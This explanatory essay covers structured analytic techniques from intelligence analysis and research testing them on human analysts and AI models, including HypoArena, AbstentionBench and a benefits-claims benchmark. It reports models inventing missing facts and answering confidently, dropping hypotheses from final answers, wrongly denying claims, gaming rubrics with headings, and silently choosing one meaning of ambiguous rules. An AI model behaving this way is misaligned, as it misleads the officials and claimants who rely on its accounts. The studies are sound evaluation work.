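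Heuer was especially worried about confirmation bias, in which an analyst picks the explanation that seems most likely, looks for evidence that supports it, and stops after finding plenty. The analyst never checks whether the same evidence supports other explanations just as well.

Two intelligence failures led the US government to take structured analytic techniques more seriously. US intelligence agencies did not prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles of them after the invasion. In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring standards for intelligence analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, says it set those standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015 and 2023.

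### Analysis of competing hypotheses, step by step

Heuer's best-known technique is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Suppose recorded infections in the school-closure case cluster around schools, and the minister asks why. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* in Heuer's book gives eight steps for answering such a question.

The adviser first lists every reasonable explanation, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities alone. Pupils may be infecting one another in class. Adults may be spreading the virus in crowded homes that happen to be near schools. Or schools may be testing more people and so finding more cases.

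In the second step, the adviser lists the evidence and arguments, including their own assumptions and anything that should be visible if an explanation were true but is not. In the third, the adviser puts these into a matrix and works row by row, marking each item as consistent (C), inconsistent (I) or not applicable (N/A) for each explanation.

| Evidence | Pupils infect one another in class | Adults spread it in crowded homes near schools | Schools test more |
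|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases are higher near schools | C | C | C |
| Hospital admissions are higher there too | C | C | I |
| In most households studied, an adult fell ill before any child | I | C | N/A |
| Cases did not fall in a one-week holiday, though testing of pupils continued | I | C | C |

In the fourth step the adviser rewords the hypotheses if necessary and deletes evidence that does not help to choose between them, which removes the top row. In the fifth step the adviser works down the columns and counts the inconsistencies. Spread in class has two, extra testing has one and crowded homes have none, so crowded homes are tentatively the best explanation. Heuer counts the evidence against each hypothesis because it is easy to list a lot of evidence for almost any reasonable hypothesis.

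The sixth step is to ask what would happen if a few crucial items were wrong. Here only two rows count against spread in class, and both are doubtful. If infected children often have no symptoms, the adult who fell ill first may have caught the virus from a child. A week may also be too short for a fall in infections to show up in test results. If the adviser changes both marks to C, spread in class has no inconsistencies either and ties with crowded homes. So the evidence cannot yet settle the fact the minister's choice depends on, and the minister needs to know that more than the original ranking.

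The adviser then reports how likely each of the three explanations is and names something to watch for. For example, if cases fell two weeks into a longer holiday, spread in class would look more likely.

### Why some evidence carries no weight

The cluster of cases near schools does not help the adviser choose among the three explanations, though it may feel like evidence that pupils are spreading the virus. Under Bayes's theorem, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis and divided by its probability under the second. If clusters are 90 percent likely under every explanation, the adviser multiplies and divides by 0.9, so the odds stay the same. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, from which a doctor can learn that the patient is ill but little about which illness it is.

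Using letters in the matrix can also lead analysts to discard evidence that matters. In the household survey example from the discussion of forecasting, a finding that children often infect their parents should raise the probability of high transmission from 0.5 to about 0.73. But an analyst could reasonably mark that finding as consistent with both high and low transmission and delete the row. Heuer suggested that analysts could write probabilities instead, which would avoid the problem, but the versions that agencies teach generally use letters or a short scale.

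### Checking assumptions and imagining failure

In a key assumptions check, analysts take a conclusion they already hold, list what must be true for it to stand, and question each item. In the RAND study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) describe a CIA assessment built this way. Its analysts found four assumptions beneath a widely shared view. For each one, they weighed the evidence, noted missing information, worked out what would follow if the assumption were false, and asked whether it might once have been true but no longer was. An adviser who did this for a school closure would have to write down "children spread the virus" and "children will stay apart when schools are shut", and would probably notice that little evidence supported the second.

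The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for testing plans. The members of a team imagine their plan has already failed, and each writes down why. A team planning to close schools to slow infections, for example, might write that infections kept rising because teenagers met at one another's homes or grandparents looked after the younger children. People find it easier to raise such doubts when they are asked to than when they have to interrupt a meeting that is going well. Intelligence analysts use a version in which they assume their leading hypothesis is wrong and look for the mistake that led them to it.

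### The standards in Directive 203

Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, sets the American standards. The 2015 text requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, four of which concern the parts of judgment relevant here.

| Tradecraft standard | Part of judgment it matches |
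|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | Recognizing unknowns, in part |
| Express and explain uncertainties | Recognizing unknowns |
| Distinguish information from assumptions and judgments | Separating evidence from judgment |
| Analyse alternatives | Weighing alternatives |
| Show relevance to the reader and address implications | – |
| Argue clearly and logically | – |
| Explain changes from earlier judgments | – |
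| Make accurate judgments | – |
| Use visual information where it helps | – |

The directive says analysts should name the causes of their uncertainty, such as gaps in their knowledge, and use fixed terms for probabilities, so that "likely" always means 55 to 80 percent. They should state any assumption an argument depends on, and what would change if it were false. For accuracy, they should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong, so a grader who applied this rule would mark down an adviser who hedged everything.

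None of the nine standards covers flagging value judgments. The directive uses "judgment" to mean a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions, and ODNI states that the agencies do not make policy recommendations, whereas a minister's adviser does. An adviser on school closures could do well on these standards by separating facts from assumptions, without mentioning that pupils would lose education to protect older people.

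The agencies wrote the directive for human analysts. In June 2024 the Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* recommended amending it for analysts who use AI tools.

### What happened when analysts used them

For years the agencies taught these techniques without finding out whether they worked. Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and analysts in 2014 and found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. The few earlier experiments had mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing made military analysts much more accurate in one of two experiments published in 2000, but made little difference in the other. In a 2004 experiment, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people with no background in intelligence work.

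Artner and colleagues also read 63 finished intelligence reports, 18 of which explicitly used a technique. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of possible outcomes, while many of the others assumed that current trends would continue. This difference is encouraging, but the analysts chose when to use a technique, and those who did may already have been inclined to consider alternatives. The reviewers did not check whether the reports in either group had been right.

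Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, avoided self-selection by randomly assigning half of 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organization to a half-day course in ACH. All 50 then had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, such as the languages he spoke, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The researchers could therefore use Bayes's theorem to find the most probable tribe, which was the Conda.

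| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence separated the hypotheses | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on key items or assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
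| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

(The lower denominators leave out analysts whose answers the researchers could not assess.)

The trained analysts worked more thoroughly but were hardly any more accurate than the untrained ones, and neither group did much better than guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time. One reason is that ACH includes no instructions for using base rates, which here were the tribes' shares of the population. The 12 facts fit the Acanda and the Conda almost equally well, so the Conda are the better answer because there are six times as many of them. Most of the trained analysts ignored this difference in population.

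Many of the trained analysts also departed from the method. Only five relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as ACH instructs, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides. They may have been sensible to ignore an instruction to discard information, but the experiment therefore tested ACH as people use it rather than as Heuer described it.

With so few analysts, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The trained group did better by about 3 percentage points, but a true benefit or harm of 20 points would also fit the data. The large gap in testing conclusions may be partly due to the answer sheets, because only the trained group's sheet included a prompt for that step. The analysts were also given all four hypotheses, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that fails on a tidy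 problem is unlikely to do better on a messy one. That is plausible for weighing evidence but less so for coming up with hypotheses.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) analysed the probabilities that the same 50 people gave for the same task, so the two papers amount to one test of ACH. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate.

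Adjusting and averaging the analysts' probabilities improved accuracy much more than training did. The researchers made each analyst's probabilities consistent with one another and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent. For example, if an analyst gave four competing hypotheses 50, 40, 30 and 20 percent, the total would be 140 instead of 100, and the smallest correction would subtract 10 from each. An official who wants accurate probabilities may therefore do better to average several advisers' answers than to train one adviser.

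Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock offered an explanation in a 2018 critique, arguing that the techniques treat bias as if it ran in only one direction. An analyst repeatedly warned about overconfidence may become underconfident, which also worsens the expected Brier score. They also argued that splitting a judgment into many small ones adds random error at each step. An ACH matrix for the tribe task has 48 cells, and only one of the 25 trained analysts scored the evidence consistently. Mandel co-wrote the critique and both papers on the experiment, so independent replications would be valuable.

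### The case for transparency

Defenders of the techniques reply that accuracy is only part of the purpose. Heuer wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision", and valued the matrix partly as a record that lets others see how the analyst reached a conclusion. Artner and colleagues report similar arguments from practitioners, who say that a written procedure shows readers which assumptions to challenge and helps groups find out exactly where they disagree. The experiment with the tribes tested people working alone, so it did not test whether the techniques help groups.

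Transparency matters a great deal for policy advice because a minister can't check whether an adviser's 70 percent estimate is right, but can notice that it depends on a survey from another country. This helps only if the record shows the adviser's actual reasoning. Nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so a reader who trusted one of those matrices would have been misled about the analyst's reasons. Heuer instructs analysts who disagree with their matrix to go back and add what they left out.

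### HypoArena: twelve techniques and fifteen models

AI models can fill in matrices without tiring, so they might benefit more than people from structured techniques. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Before the Action* with HypoArena, a benchmark released in July 2026. They began with 988 finished documents, including scientific papers, company filings with analysts' commentary, reports on computer outages, and official accident investigations. An AI agent rewrote each document to remove the conclusions while keeping the facts, and a second agent checked that none of the conclusions remained. Experts examined a sample of 60 cases and passed 92 percent of them on every criterion.

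In an industrial accident case, for example, the model received the timeline, instrument readings and maintenance history, but not the investigators' conclusion about the cause. It had to propose explanations worth investigating and give the evidence for each. An adviser faces much the same task in the first week of an epidemic.

Fifteen models answered every case in two ways. They answered directly in one, and in the other they could choose from 12 techniques, including ACH, an assumptions check and a premortem, and feed the results of each into the next. A separate model, Seed 2.0 Pro, then compared the answers in pairs. It judged each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, because AI judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

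The researchers turned these verdicts into ratings with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength. Ignoring ties, the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so a competitor three times as strong as its opponent should win three quarters of the time. The published ratings use a scale with 1,500 as the starting point.

The techniques raised the rating of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by 88 points and lowered that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by nearly 60. Nine models gained and six lost, with an average change of about zero. A model's strength without the techniques did not predict whether they would help it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model when answering directly, gained 7 points, while Opus, which was almost as strong, had the largest loss.

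Zhong and colleagues do not discuss it, but their published ratings show that the average combines opposite results from different fields. The techniques helped 11 of the 15 models in finance, computer outages and accidents, where models could submit several hypotheses, and raised ratings by an average of 25 points. They hurt 12 of the 15 in the three scientific fields, where models had to submit a single hypothesis, and lowered ratings by about the same amount. Perhaps procedures for generating and comparing alternatives help only when the answer can include more than one. This is a guess, because the fields differ in other ways too, but if it is right, the techniques may help with policy advice, where a good answer usually contains more than one possibility.

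Even the gains may come from working through a case several times rather than from the techniques. Models that used the techniques made several passes instead of one, and HypoArena did not test extra passes without them. Telling a model to write a draft and revise it might have helped as much.

### Hypotheses lost along the way

When Zhong and colleagues read some of the models' working, they found that models sometimes identified several plausible explanations and then left most of them out of the final answer, which they call candidate compression. This could explain some of the losses, although they did not count how often it happened. In the school case, a model might consider crowded homes and extra testing in its notes but tell the minister only about spread in class. Heuer's seventh step, reporting on all the hypotheses, guards against this.

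A much smaller comparison points in the same direction. Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM*, gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. An answer key listed the relevant facts and 15 hypotheses. GPT-4 generated hypotheses directly in one condition and followed set steps in the other. The researchers compared its results with those from an earlier study in which untrained people recruited online divided up the same task.

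| | Facts covered (in full) | Hypotheses covered, of 15 (in full) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 17 (17) | 4 (4) |
| GPT-4, straight to hypotheses | 6 (0) | 10 (6) |
| GPT-4, step by step | 9 (5) | 3 (3) |

When GPT-4 followed the steps, it identified more of the facts but lost most of the hypotheses it had produced with the direct prompt. The results are weak evidence about current systems, because they come from one puzzle and a very old model, and the direct prompt had not asked for a list of facts. But whether the procedure seemed to help or harm would have depended on whether an evaluator counted only facts or only hypotheses.

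### Marks out of five and head-to-head comparisons

HypoArena also tested two ways of grading. The judge compared answers in pairs and scored each answer from 1 to 5 on up to six criteria, such as how well the hypotheses fit the facts, whether they went beyond the obvious, and whether they covered different possibilities. The scores bunched near the top, with every competitor averaging between 4.00 and 4.85 and at least 95 percent of assessments in the scientific fields at 4 or higher. Zhong and colleagues suggest that when there is no answer key, choosing the better of two answers is easier for a judge than giving a low score.

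The pairwise ratings spread the models over more than 360 points, but that spread proves nothing by itself. The size of a rating point is arbitrary, and multiplying the 1-to-5 marks by a hundred would spread them out too. Better evidence is that the pairwise rankings changed little when other judges made the comparisons. Experts in three fields made 1,500 comparisons and produced almost the same overall ranking, though they agreed with the AI judge much less in biomedicine than in finance. A second AI judge also ranked the models similarly, even though the two AI judges gave the same verdict on only 66 percent of individual pairs. Pairwise comparison therefore looks useful for ranking models over hundreds of cases, but much less useful for judging a single piece of advice.

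The two methods also put different answers at the top. The researchers had anonymously entered a set of reference hypotheses that an AI model had extracted from the original experts' documents. This set came first on the 1-to-5 marks, but only eighth of 31 in the pairwise ratings that covered both ways of answering. The difference may be partly due to the judge's instructions, which for the pairwise comparisons were to prefer a few well-grounded hypotheses to many loose ones. Someone investigating an accident might prefer the longer list, because checking one extra explanation takes little effort compared with the harm that missing the true one could do.

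Neither method shows whether an answer is good enough to use. A ranking would put one adviser above another even if both had missed the most important fact, and marks that are nearly all above 4 would not reveal that omission either. HypoArena also scores only whether the judge found the hypotheses well reasoned, not whether they were true.

### Aids for the adviser and criteria for the grader

An evaluator can use these techniques in two ways, and the evidence for each is different. The first is to give them to a model as instructions. HypoArena suggests that evaluators should not assume this helps. They have to test each model with and without the techniques, on tasks like the ones the model will face, and repeat the test when a new version comes out. The models in HypoArena date from the first half of 2026, and several already have successors.

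The other use is as a source of criteria for grading advice, however the adviser produced it. This doesn't depend on whether ACH makes anyone more accurate. A minister needs to know that the case for closing schools assumes children spread the virus, whether the adviser discovered this with a matrix or in the bath. From the techniques and Directive 203, an evaluator could draw up questions such as these:

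- Does the advice name the assumption on which the recommendation depends, and what would change if it were false?
- Does it consider at least one other explanation that fits the same facts?
- Does it rely on evidence that would look the same under every explanation?
- Does it name a future observation that would change the recommendation?

The evaluator would have to add a question about value judgments, which the directive omits.

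If the same list of questions is used both to instruct a model and to grade it, the model can earn marks by writing a heading for each question. Artner and colleagues warn that human analysts can also turn the techniques into box-checking. A grader can guard against this by checking whether the stated reasons affect the conclusion. If an adviser recommends closing schools because children spread the virus, the grader can change only that fact in the question, ask again, and see whether the recommendation changes.

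## Tests with missing or ambiguous information

A grader can also delete a fact from a question, instead of changing it, to see whether the adviser notices the gap. In many tests of AI models, researchers take a question with a clear answer, remove something the answer depends on, and see whether the model answers anyway. To test for ambiguity, they keep the facts and add a term or instruction with two reasonable readings.

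A good adviser notices when a fact is missing or a term is unclear, identifies it, explains how the advice depends on it, and then asks about it or withholds advice. Many tests score only whether the model withheld advice, because that is the easiest part to check automatically.

### Why the questions come in pairs

The minister's question about closing schools has no answer key, so a tester has to simplify it. Suppose the minister will close the schools if that would delay the epidemic by at least a week, and otherwise keep them open. According to the brief, closure would delay the epidemic by two weeks if children transmit the virus a great deal, and not at all if they hardly transmit it. One version of the brief adds that household tracing has found a great deal of transmission by children, so the right answer is to close the schools. The other version omits the tracing result, so the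 right answer is that the choice depends on how much children transmit the virus. The two versions form a matched pair because they differ only in whether they include the tracing result.

A tester who used only incomplete briefs would give full marks to a model that always asked for more information. Adding an equal number of complete briefs lowers that model's score to 50 percent. A model that always answers, and answers the complete briefs correctly, also gets 50 percent. Neither can tell a complete brief from an incomplete one. If the tester gives credit only when a model handles both the complete and incomplete versions of a brief correctly, both models score zero.

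A model that is right on 90 percent of complete briefs and 80 percent of incomplete ones is right on 85 percent of all the briefs, but if its errors are independent, it gets both briefs right in only 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of the pairs. The figure could range from 70 to 80 percent, depending on how often both errors fall in the same pair. Reporting the two rates separately would also expose a model that does much better on one kind of brief than the other. Matching is useful because it rules out other explanations for a high score. If the incomplete briefs were shorter, or all about epidemics, a model could score well by abstaining on short briefs or on epidemics.

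### Four responses that can look alike

Suppose the minister would close the schools only if doing so gained a delay of at least three weeks. Closure would gain two weeks at most, so the schools should stay open however much children transmit the disease. The adviser no longer needs the tracing result that is missing from the brief. A tester therefore has to distinguish at least four responses, all of which may sound careful.

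| Response | What the adviser might write | What the tester needs to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket caution | "More evidence would be advisable before any closure." | A complete brief, for which this reply is wrong |
| Naming the right gap | "This depends on how much children transmit." | A record of which fact the tester removed |
| Asking the most useful question | "When will the household tracing results arrive?" | Several missing facts, only one of which could change the advice |
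| Advice that holds either way | "Keep them open, since closing gains two weeks at most." | A brief in which the missing fact does not affect the best choice |

### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025) is the broadest test of abstention. It reported how 20 language models handled questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 with no definite answer. Some of these had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others left out a necessary detail. For example, a dog owner states the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

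The models' results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. The researchers also compared two reasoning models, trained to write out their working at length before answering, with versions that lacked this training. The reasoning models' abstention scores were 24 percent lower on average. They often expressed doubt in their working, then made up the missing detail and gave a definite answer.

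This is limited evidence about current systems. The 24 percent figure comes from two open models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, and even the best-known systems in the wider comparison, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, are long out of date. The definition of abstention also included caveats and partial answers, so a model could get credit for being cautious about every question. An AI judge applied this definition and matched human labels 88 percent of the time.

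A later study suggests that the harm may come from what developers reward rather than from reasoning at length. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) compared small reasoning models with 83 people. The people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and abstained more reliably than the models. The models usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but then kept going.

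The researchers retrained four of the models with a reward for stopping sooner. For an unanswerable question, the reward was

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the model abstains, 0 if not) − 0.5 × (share of the working after the first mention of the gap)

Suppose a model mentions the gap in sentence 10, writes 30 more sentences and then abstains. Three quarters of its sentences come after the mention, so it scores 0.625. If it had abstained after sentence 12, it would have scored about 0.92.

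The retrained models abstained more often when they should. The abstract gives an average gain of 14.7 percent, and the results section gives 17.5 percentage points. The models' reasoning became 44 percent shorter, while their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. When the researchers rewarded only correct responses, abstention also improved, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 2 points. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the training questions, about 60 percent of which were unanswerable, because training only on answerable questions never rewards abstaining. Nobody has shown that the same training works on the much larger models that officials are likely to use.

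### Deciding benefit claims with facts withheld

Caseworkers who handle unemployment benefits constantly have to judge whether they know enough to decide a claim. Mistakes can be serious, as in 2015, when Michigan's automated system wrongly accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to write 250 test questions, and withheld critical facts from 56 percent of them.

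In one case, a worker resigns after the employer cuts their pay from $35 to $25 an hour. To decide whether the worker qualifies, a caseworker has to know whether the worker objected and consider whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's. If the file doesn't include such facts, the right response is "inconclusive", with a list of what to find out.

In April 2026 the researchers reported results for four widely available tools: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM. They gave every tool the same laws and official guidance. The tools were right on 84 to 90 percent of the complete cases but, on average, only 15 percent of the incomplete ones. Claude wrongly denied the claim in 68 percent of the incomplete cases, even though none contained a disqualifying fact.

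The standard instructions probably contributed to this, because they asked for a "clear determination" in one paragraph. When the researchers told the models to answer "inconclusive" if critical facts were missing, GPT 5.2 improved from 30 to 90 percent on incomplete cases but fell from 85 to 68 percent on complete ones. Claude still reached only 44 percent on incomplete cases, so the original wording does not explain all of its failures.

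| Model and method | Complete cases right | Incomplete cases right | Pairs right, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard instructions | 84% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT 5.2, standard instructions | 85% | 30% | 26% |
| GPT 5.2, told to withhold decisions when facts are missing | 68% | 90% | 61% |
| GPT 5.2, told to explore several lines of reasoning and look for gaps | 53% | 96% | 51% |
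| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a checklist of required facts | 89% | 89% | 79% |

(Afane and colleagues did not score pairs. The last column multiplies the two before it, to show how much each method loses by being too bold or too cautious.)

The checklist method divides the work among three copies of the model. The first lists everything the law and guidance require, without assessing the case. The second marks each item as satisfied or unaddressed, quoting the case file for each satisfied item. The third reviews those marks and decides whether any remaining gap could change the outcome. The system decides the claim or names the facts it needs only after this review. As in a key assumptions check, the model has to write down what must be true before it accepts a conclusion. When a single copy did all three jobs at once, overall accuracy fell from 89 to 78 percent.

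The method is promising for any office that applies written rules. It will be harder to apply to the school closure, because no law lists the facts a minister needs before closing schools. The adviser would have to draw up the checklist, and could leave out transmission by children. Afane and colleagues acknowledge that real files contain ambiguous statements, conflicting accounts and facts of disputed relevance, which are harder to handle than a fact that has simply been deleted.

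### Ask, relax or act

The benefits study tested whether models notice when important information is missing. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) also tested whether they ignore missing information that does not matter. Its tasks were small puzzles about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people. A program could work out every acceptable answer to each puzzle.

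The program first finds the acceptable actions for each possible value of the missing information. If at least one action is acceptable for every value, the model should act. If each value has an acceptable action but no single action works for all of them, the model should ask for the missing information. If no action meets the stated conditions, more information about preferences won't help, so the model should propose the smallest permitted change to those conditions, which the researchers call "relaxing" them.

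In the school case, the adviser should ask whether the minister would close schools for a one-week delay, and act if the minister wants three weeks. If the minister insists on a three-week delay and allows only school closures, the adviser should explain that this is impossible and suggest which condition to loosen.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right choice on 92.6 percent of 4,320 tasks and got both tasks right in 85.6 percent of the matched pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted. It was right on about 86 percent of those tasks and 99 percent of the rest. The product of these rates is 85 percent, close to its actual score on pairs, so its errors on the two tasks in a pair were roughly independent. Claude Sonnet 5 also erred mostly on tasks where it should have acted, which accounted for 468 of its 551 errors.

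These models usually erred by stepping in unnecessarily, whereas the models in the benefits study usually erred by deciding too soon. Newer models may be more cautious, but the tests also differ. The benefits instructions required a clear determination, while Li and colleagues included asking among the permitted responses.

The wording of the instructions affected the scores in this study. When the researchers spelled out what each type of answer had to contain, Claude's score on pairs rose from 74 to 82 percent. When they also asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possibility, Claude's score rose to 89 percent and Astra's reached 95 percent. An official could likewise ask an adviser to state the best option under each plausible value of the missing fact.

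Unclear instructions can also cause a correct decision to be scored as a failure. Under the original instructions, Astra correctly chose to relax a condition in all 720 tasks that called for it, but the checking program rejected every answer because a required field was blank or absent. The instructions had not consistently specified that field.

The preference puzzles hid only one comparison, so a model that knew it had to ask about preferences had little trouble finding the question. Choosing among several questions is harder. On QuestBench, an earlier benchmark that Afane and colleagues cite, models that could solve complete logic and maths problems picked the right clarifying question only 40 to 50 percent of the time. In MediQ, a simulated medical consultation, telling models to ask questions made them perform 11 percent worse than having them diagnose immediately. Asking more questions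 is therefore not a reliable sign of better judgment.

### Instructions with more than one reading

Someone has to decide what an unclear instruction means, whereas a missing fact can simply be supplied. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) uses 30 invented business decisions, each with three deliberate ambiguities. One decision was about launching an AI companion that test users were becoming dependent on. The company's constitution prohibited features that create dependency, but an investor wanted daily use. The task also called for "broad market adoption" without defining it, and mentioned an upcoming safety summit without saying what it might decide.

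In March 2026 the researchers reported that four models had found between 83 percent (DeepSeek 3.2) and 96 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the planted ambiguities. Even random guessing would have averaged 75 percent, because the researchers had defined four types of ambiguity for the models, planted three of them in each task, and told the models to name exactly three. Any three types a model named would include at least two of the planted ones. The test also did not measure whether a model would mention an ambiguity without being told to look for one.

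Management experts then resolved some or all of the ambiguities, and Gemini gave advice on each version. An AI judge scored the advice from 1 to 5. The average score for keeping to the constraints rose from 3.15 with all three ambiguities present to 4.53 with none, while the scores for actionability hardly changed. This suggests that an adviser can write a plan that looks practical without knowing what the client wants, but the judge's actionability scores were mostly high and did not reliably match human managers' scores.

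In the companion case, Gemini recommended launching with limits and warnings both before and after the experts clarified the task. Their clarification put users' health ahead of the investor's demand, as Gemini had already assumed, so the unchanged recommendation doesn't show that the advice would hold under either priority. To find out whether the ambiguity mattered, the researchers would also have had to clarify the task in the investor's favour and see whether the recommendation changed.

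### Unclear rules for returning goods

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) used ambiguities in Amazon's actual returns policy. Amazon accepts items in "unused" condition, but people can disagree about whether trying on a pair of shoes counts as using them. The researchers wrote 40 return requests and paired each with ten simulated customers. Four models acted as the customer-service agent and could, for example, give a full or partial refund, offer a replacement, refuse, or pass the case to a person.

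In results published in May 2026, all four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2 percent of the 400 scenarios. Some of this disagreement was random, because repeated runs of the same model matched only 29 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the model. Four models are also much less likely to agree than two. If each of the other three had an independent 35 percent chance of matching the first, all four would agree about 4 percent of the time. The low figure therefore doesn't prove that each model has its own consistent interpretation of the rules.

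Disagreement between the models does not mean that any of them was wrong. Two people who judged which outcomes were plausible in ten of the cases also disagreed substantially. The agent's assigned manner also affected its decisions, which is more worrying for a public office. In all four models, agents told to be very helpful refused fewer requests than agents told to be direct. An agency could therefore change who receives a payment by adjusting a chatbot's tone, even if the rules stayed the same.

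### When a model settles the meaning silently

An official who receives only a model's final answer may not realize that the rule could be read another way. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model picks one legitimate meaning of a term and bypasses the discussion through which people would normally settle its meaning. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. A yes-or-no answer would hide that the Bible is a borderline case. It could also hide a choice about values, since someone has to decide what the rule is meant to protect.

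Gur-Arieh and colleagues respond to the objection that people settle unclear terms all the time. They reply that a court or agency usually does so under its own name and gives reasons that others can challenge. They add that people may accept a chatbot's polished answer as final while treating a colleague's opinion as a starting point, and that one model can apply its reading to a vast number of cases. They concede that models often have to choose one reading to be useful. Their argument is conceptual and draws on examples, so it gives testers something to look for but does not establish how often silent choices cause harm.

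It also implies that agreement among models is the wrong thing to measure. If all four retail models had refused the same refund, they would have passed a consistency test, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues would be more concerned, because users would have even less chance of learning that another reading existed. They suggest showing several readings side by side. They also describe a system that judges each case under several paraphrases of the same rule and sends the case to a person if the verdicts differ.

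A tester could use another matched pair to check whether a model chooses between meanings without saying so. In one version, the minister asks how to "protect children". In the other, the minister explains that this means preventing infections among pupils. The model should point out both meanings in the first version and answer directly in the second. It would fail the pair if it always listed possible meanings or never did.

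### Noticing without being told to look

The instructions in many of these tests warn the model that something may be missing or unclear. Ankit Maloo, of the company Clio AI, tried to remove such hints in *KWBench* (2026), a collection of 223 professional tasks in which the obvious approach is wrong. The files contain all the necessary facts, but nothing marks the important ones.

In one task, a company wants to know why customers are leaving. Most survey respondents blamed the price, but the response rate had fallen from 80 to 15 percent. A good analyst would notice that the survey reveals little about customers who didn't respond. In another task, a manager wants a performance plan for a difficult engineer who once sued a former employer and is the only person responsible for three critical systems. Maloo thinks the plan may end up as evidence in court, so its goals should be objective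 and should not depend on colleagues' cooperation. Every leading model wrote a conventional plan and scored zero.

In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 27.9 percent of the tasks it completed, counting the best of three full runs. To pass a task, a model had to meet all five essential criteria. A model that met each criterion 77.5 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 28 percent of tasks, so a model with a low pass rate may still meet most of the essential criteria. Even so, the failures could easily mislead a reader, because models that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria, such as depth and detail.

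The scores also depend on Maloo's idea of good professional judgment. Practitioners reviewed the scenarios and the reasoning behind them, but another expert might reject some of the essential criteria. The obvious reading is also wrong in every KWBench task, with no matched tasks in which it is right. Suppose a company that sells online lessons sends the minister a memo in favour of closing schools. A good adviser would point out the company's interest. An adviser who suspected a hidden motive behind every memo would do the same, but would be much less useful when a memo had no hidden motive.

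### Gaps that testers cannot plant

A tester can remove a fact from a test case only if someone already knows that it matters. When halogenated hydrocarbons were first assessed, a tester could have withheld data on whether they were poisonous, but not on their effect on the ozone layer, which nobody yet suspected. A high score on tests with deliberately removed facts is therefore evidence of how an adviser handles known kinds of missing information, but much weaker evidence of how the adviser would handle a gap that nobody anticipated.

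Planted gaps may also be too easy to find. For some of their maths questions, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final sentence. A question such as "How many apples are left?" is obviously incomplete, whereas a long brief on school closures can read smoothly without any figure for transmission by children. A few words can also give the answer away. While preparing KWBench, Maloo found a file that described contract terms as "surprisingly loose", and replaced the comment with the terms themselves.

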